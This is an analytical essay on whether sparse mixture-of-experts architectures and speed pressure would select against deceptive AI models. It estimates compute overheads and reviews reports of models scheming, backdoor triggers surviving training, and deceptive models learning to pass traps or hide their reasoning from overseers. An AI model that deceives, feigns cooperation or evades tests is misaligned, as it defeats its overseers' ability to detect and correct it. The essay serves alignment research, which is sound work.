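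Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, discusses another of Hubinger's arguments, which applies when a model has to handle many different tasks. The fastest approach may be to learn a general method for finding solutions, but a fast search doesn't necessarily find a fast solution. The model as a whole could be fast while the program it finds and runs is slow enough to include deceptive reasoning. Carauleanu suggests that penalizing running time in the training loss may constrain the inner search as well.

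The original argument is about circuits, which run every part on every input. In a comment on Carauleanu's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes that a circuit can't memorize a big table and use only part of it, and that a program with this ability could always answer faster from a table than by learning a method. Routing gives a network some of this ability, since the experts a token doesn't use take no computation. A sparse design may therefore make memorization more attractive relative to an inner search. This extension to sparse models is an inference, and a router that picks from a few hundred experts is much coarser than a table with an entry for every input.

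### Whether developers could afford a strong speed bias

Hubinger's main reason for pessimism is that a strong bias toward speed would make models worse. He cites double descent, in which errors on new data first fall as networks grow, then rise to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data, then fall again. If we use size as a measure of computation, picking the fastest model that fits the data means picking the one at the peak.

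He concludes that real-world data fit a simplicity prior better than a speed prior, and predicts that developers will move away from favoring speed as they look for models that generalize well. The growth in active parameters between generations of Kimi, DeepSeek and Mistral models partly supports his prediction, because developers keep using more computation per token when it improves the model.

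The evidence from double descent has weaknesses. Carlsmith cites Rohin Shah's point that current language models don't fit all their training data, so they aren't near the peak. *Musings on the Speed Prior* replies that the problem applies to total size but apparently not to depth, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. Penalizing depth might therefore reduce performance only slightly. But adding experts doesn't remove layers, so choosing a sparse model for the usual reason doesn't penalize depth.

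Architecture choice also differs from the procedure Hubinger criticizes, which looks for the smallest network that fits the data. Developers look for the lowest loss they can get from a compute budget, and sparse networks usually achieve it. Developers adopt sparse designs when the savings in computation come with good performance, which is why these designs are competitive and also why they exert only mild pressure toward speed.

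### Which penalty a sparse design keeps

A prior that favors both speed and simplicity penalizes a deceptive model for its extra computation and an honest model for its longer description of the goal. Developers who choose architectures by loss per FLOP penalize computation much more than storage. Clark's law gives a rough idea of how much more.

A model with 1 billion active parameters and 128 experts in each sparse layer has about 39 billion total parameters if about 30% of the equivalent dense model's parameters are in the blocks that become sparse. Under the S-BASE fit, removing 1% of the active parameters (10 million) while keeping total storage the same raises the loss by about 0.045%. Removing 1% of the experts (about 384 million stored parameters) while keeping the active parameters the same raises it by about 0.019%. Per parameter, reducing computation therefore raises the loss about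 90 times as much as reducing storage.

The penalty is negligible if an honest model needs an extra million stored parameters to describe the intended goal, but about 90 times as large if a deceptive model uses a million active parameters on every token. On this account, the penalty on computation remains while the penalty on description length nearly disappears, which favors honesty. In a dense model, every parameter takes both storage and computation, so the two penalties don't separate in this way.

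Pressure on computation would select against deception only if the model works it out afresh each time it runs. Storing the conclusion replaces much of that computation with storage, which a sparse model has plenty of. The model would still have to check when to switch goals, but that might take very little computation.

Giving a network more storage doesn't necessarily weaken the preference for short descriptions. Carauleanu suggests that adding parameters strengthens the simplicity prior, because gradient descent then has more models from which to find the simplest. If that applies to experts, adding storage that requires little compute could strengthen the preference for simple goals. The experiments on memorization show that sparse networks use their extra storage for facts, but not whether gradient descent would also use it to describe an intended goal in full.

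### How large an overhead developers would notice

Even if deception always took extra computation, developers could select against it only if the cost showed up in their measurements. We can estimate how large it would have to be. Suppose deceptive reasoning takes up a share s of a model's active parameters and contributes nothing to prediction. The model then performs like one with (1 − s) times as many active parameters. If loss falls as active parameters to the power α, its loss rises by a factor of

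(1 − s)^(−α)

Clark and colleagues estimated α as 0.078 for dense models. Their S-BASE coefficients give about 0.064 for 128 experts (0.082 − 0.009 × 1.961). Experts help small models more than large ones, so loss depends less on active parameters in a sparse model.

| Share of active parameters used for deception | Increase in loss, dense | Increase in loss, 128 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.006% |
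| 1% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 0.40% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 0.83% | 0.68% |

An overhead s of about 1.3% in the dense model, or 1.5% in the sparse one, raises the loss by 0.1%. Wan and colleagues counted designs within that margin as near-optimal, so developers would have little reason to reject a design over a smaller overhead. Loss also varies by up to 0.01 between random seeds. At the losses Clark's law predicts for 1 billion active parameters, that variation would hide an overhead of about 5% in the dense model and 7% in the sparse one.

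Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% is far below all of these thresholds. Diverting that much computation would raise a loss of 2.5 by about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of the variation between seeds. But his figure covers only the decision to play along. Constant checking for traps or early undermining might use several percent of a model's computation, which researchers could detect with repeated runs.

Routing could further reduce the average share of computation used for deception. In a model with 60 sparse layers that uses eight experts per token, one expert in one layer does 1/480 of the experts' computation for a token, or about 0.2%. If the router sent only one token in 100 to an expert devoted to deception, that expert's average share would be about 0.002%.

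The estimate may overstate the overhead of deceptive reasoning because it assumes that such reasoning is useless for prediction. Planning and understanding people are useful for many tasks, and the model could use the same machinery for deception. The estimate also extends Clark's law to larger models and applies it to text prediction, whereas later training rewards other things. On a difficult task with a tight time limit, losing 1% of the computation could matter more than you would expect from the change in average loss.

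### When choosing an architecture changes the goal

Even if developers could measure loss more precisely, they would still be choosing between architectures, and an architecture doesn't specify a goal. If a design that uses less computation and one that uses more are equally likely to produce a deceptive model, choosing the first leaves the probability of deception unchanged.

Suppose there are two candidates, and that paying attention to cost raises the chance that developers choose the cheap one from 50% to 90%. With invented probabilities of deception for each design, the overall probability changes as follows:

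| How cost and deception are related | Deceptive if cheap | Deceptive if expensive | Overall, 50% cheap | Overall, 90% cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not related | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Cheap design is safer | 10% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| Cheap design is riskier | 30% | 10% | 20% | 28% |

The change in the overall probability of deception equals the increase in the low-compute design's share multiplied by the difference between the two designs' probabilities of deception. When the low-compute design is safer, the change is 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.30), a fall of 8 percentage points. Selecting for low compute affects goals only if compute use and goals are correlated across the candidates, and it can make deception more or less likely. This condition follows from the probability formula for the outer loop, and no source in this literature appears to state it for architectures.

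There is little reason to expect a strong correlation between computation and deceptive goals among the designs that developers consider. A ten-step decision to pretend to cooperate would fit in a network with 27 layers as easily as in one with 43. A tight enough limit on computation might exclude long deceptive plans, but it would also exclude long honest ones.

The timing of the choice makes a correlation even harder to detect. Developers usually compare architectures by training small models to predict text. Hubinger guesses that this kind of training won't produce deceptive models, partly because predicting text is a simple objective, and that later training on something like human approval is more likely to. If he's right, the small models in a scaling study use no computation for deception, so their losses contain no information about it. A large model built with the chosen architecture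 could still become deceptive during later training, months after the choice was made.

### Whether a tight budget changes what gradient descent learns

One reply is that selection can also happen within a single architecture, during training. When developers choose a smaller active network, each active parameter matters more to performance, so repurposing parameters used for deception would lower the loss more. Carlsmith makes a related point about slack, meaning how much inefficiency training tolerates. Deceptive models should do worse when thinking time is scarce.

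Under Clark's law, the sparse model with 1 billion active parameters matches the dense one with 3.8 billion. If a deceptive routine occupies 1 million parameters on every token, it raises the loss by about 0.002% in the dense model and 0.006% in the sparse one. The pressure against the routine is about three times as strong in the sparse model, but very small in both. Gradient descent could still respond to it, because training averages over far more data than a developer's comparison of a few runs and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the difference.

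But gradient descent may have an easier way to save the computation than removing the deceptive goal. It could store the conclusion, simplify the check or move the routine into an expert that most tokens never use. Hubinger also argues that the result of training can depend on the path it takes. Replacing an established deceptive goal might require many coordinated changes, so gradient descent might not reach an honest model even if that model would have slightly lower loss.

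The computation budget gets tighter only if developers shrink the active network, and many instead keep it the same size and use sparsity to improve the model. Every setting of the weights takes the same computation, so leaving spare capacity unused saves no computation.

Written reasoning gives training more control over how long a model computes, because the model can stop early. Hubinger suggests that it might act as a speed prior on average computation if training favors the shortest chain of reasoning that solves each problem. There would then be no reason to use tokens on deceptive planning for easy problems. He thinks deception might still be the easiest way to reach a good answer on hard problems that need long reasoning anyway. Penalizing length could also move the planning from the text into the network's hidden layers, where people can't read it.

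### Evidence from dense and sparse models

Researchers could measure the correlation between sparsity and deception. They would train dense and sparse models on the same data, put both through the same later training, and test how often each deceives or pursues an unintended goal in new situations. A brief search found no such experiment.

Both dense and sparse models have reportedly schemed. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) collects other groups' test results, in which Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, schemed in pursuit of goals the testers gave it, and Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model, took covert actions. These results suggest that neither architecture rules out this behavior, but they come from different tests, so they can't show which architecture is more prone to it.

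*Output Dilution* (2026) offers the nearest controlled comparison, which is of how two models represent moral concepts. It compares the sparse model OLMoE with OLMo-2 1B, a dense model from the same laboratory with a similar number of active parameters. Moral information was spread almost evenly across OLMoE's experts, so removing or retraining a few "moral" experts wouldn't give developers much control. The moral signal was also weaker in OLMoE's output, and an amount of random noise that overwhelmed it left the dense model's signal intact. These results show a difference in how robustly the models represent moral concepts, but they don't show what either model would try to achieve.

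Routing may have a more direct effect on safety training. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make a sparse model safer partly by changing which experts it uses. When the researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B and then restored its original routing, its harmlessness score fell by about 0.4. Their method, designed to prevent this shortcut, scored at least 0.97. They also found the shortcut in OLMoE and a Qwen model.

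In a sparse model, safety training may leave harmful behavior in experts that the router has learned to avoid. A dense model has no router, but it can also keep behavior that its training never triggers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies that apply under different conditions. It cites the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which unwanted behavior survived reinforcement learning when the training prompts left out its trigger phrase. Measuring whether sparse models keep more of this behavior than dense ones would be a more promising test of the link between architecture and goals than comparing their computation.

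### Selecting on behavior instead

Developers can also reject a model because of what it does. For example, a company might shelve a planned release because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized. A model can overstep its authority without being deceptive, but the company would be judging it on behavior the company cares about rather than on extra computation that may or may not accompany that behavior.

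Selecting models by their behavior reduces the share that are deceptive even when deception is unrelated to compute use. Suppose again that 20% of candidate models are deceptive, and that a test catches half of them and never rejects an honest one. Of 100 candidates, 90 pass, and 10 of those, or about 11%, are deceptive. That is slightly better than the 12% in the example where the architecture that used less compute was much safer, and developers don't need to know how architecture affects goals.

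Testing for deception has a weakness, which is that deceptive models try to pass the tests. Hubinger expects traps to catch some early ones but to stop working as models get better at recognizing them. He also warns against just retraining a model that fails. Gradient descent could make it less deceptive or more careful about when it reveals itself, and he thinks the second is more likely because it takes a smaller change. *A testable framework for AI alignment* notes that training against scheming substantially reduced covert actions in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for such behavior, but didn't eliminate them. It's unclear how much of the reduction came from models that had learned to hide better.

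Rejecting a model outright doesn't teach it to hide. But if developers keep changing their methods until a model passes, they are still selecting for models that pass, whether or not the models are honest.

Pressure on computation could help in a way that architecture choice alone doesn't. Carlsmith suggests making the traps more sophisticated, so that a deceptive model has to think harder to tell them from real opportunities, while limiting its thinking time. Realistic traps could raise the overhead from a fraction of a percent to a level that affects performance, and requiring the model to plan in readable text would make the extra reasoning easier to see. Developers would have to add these measures deliberately, and Carlsmith cautions that they could make the model less competitive.
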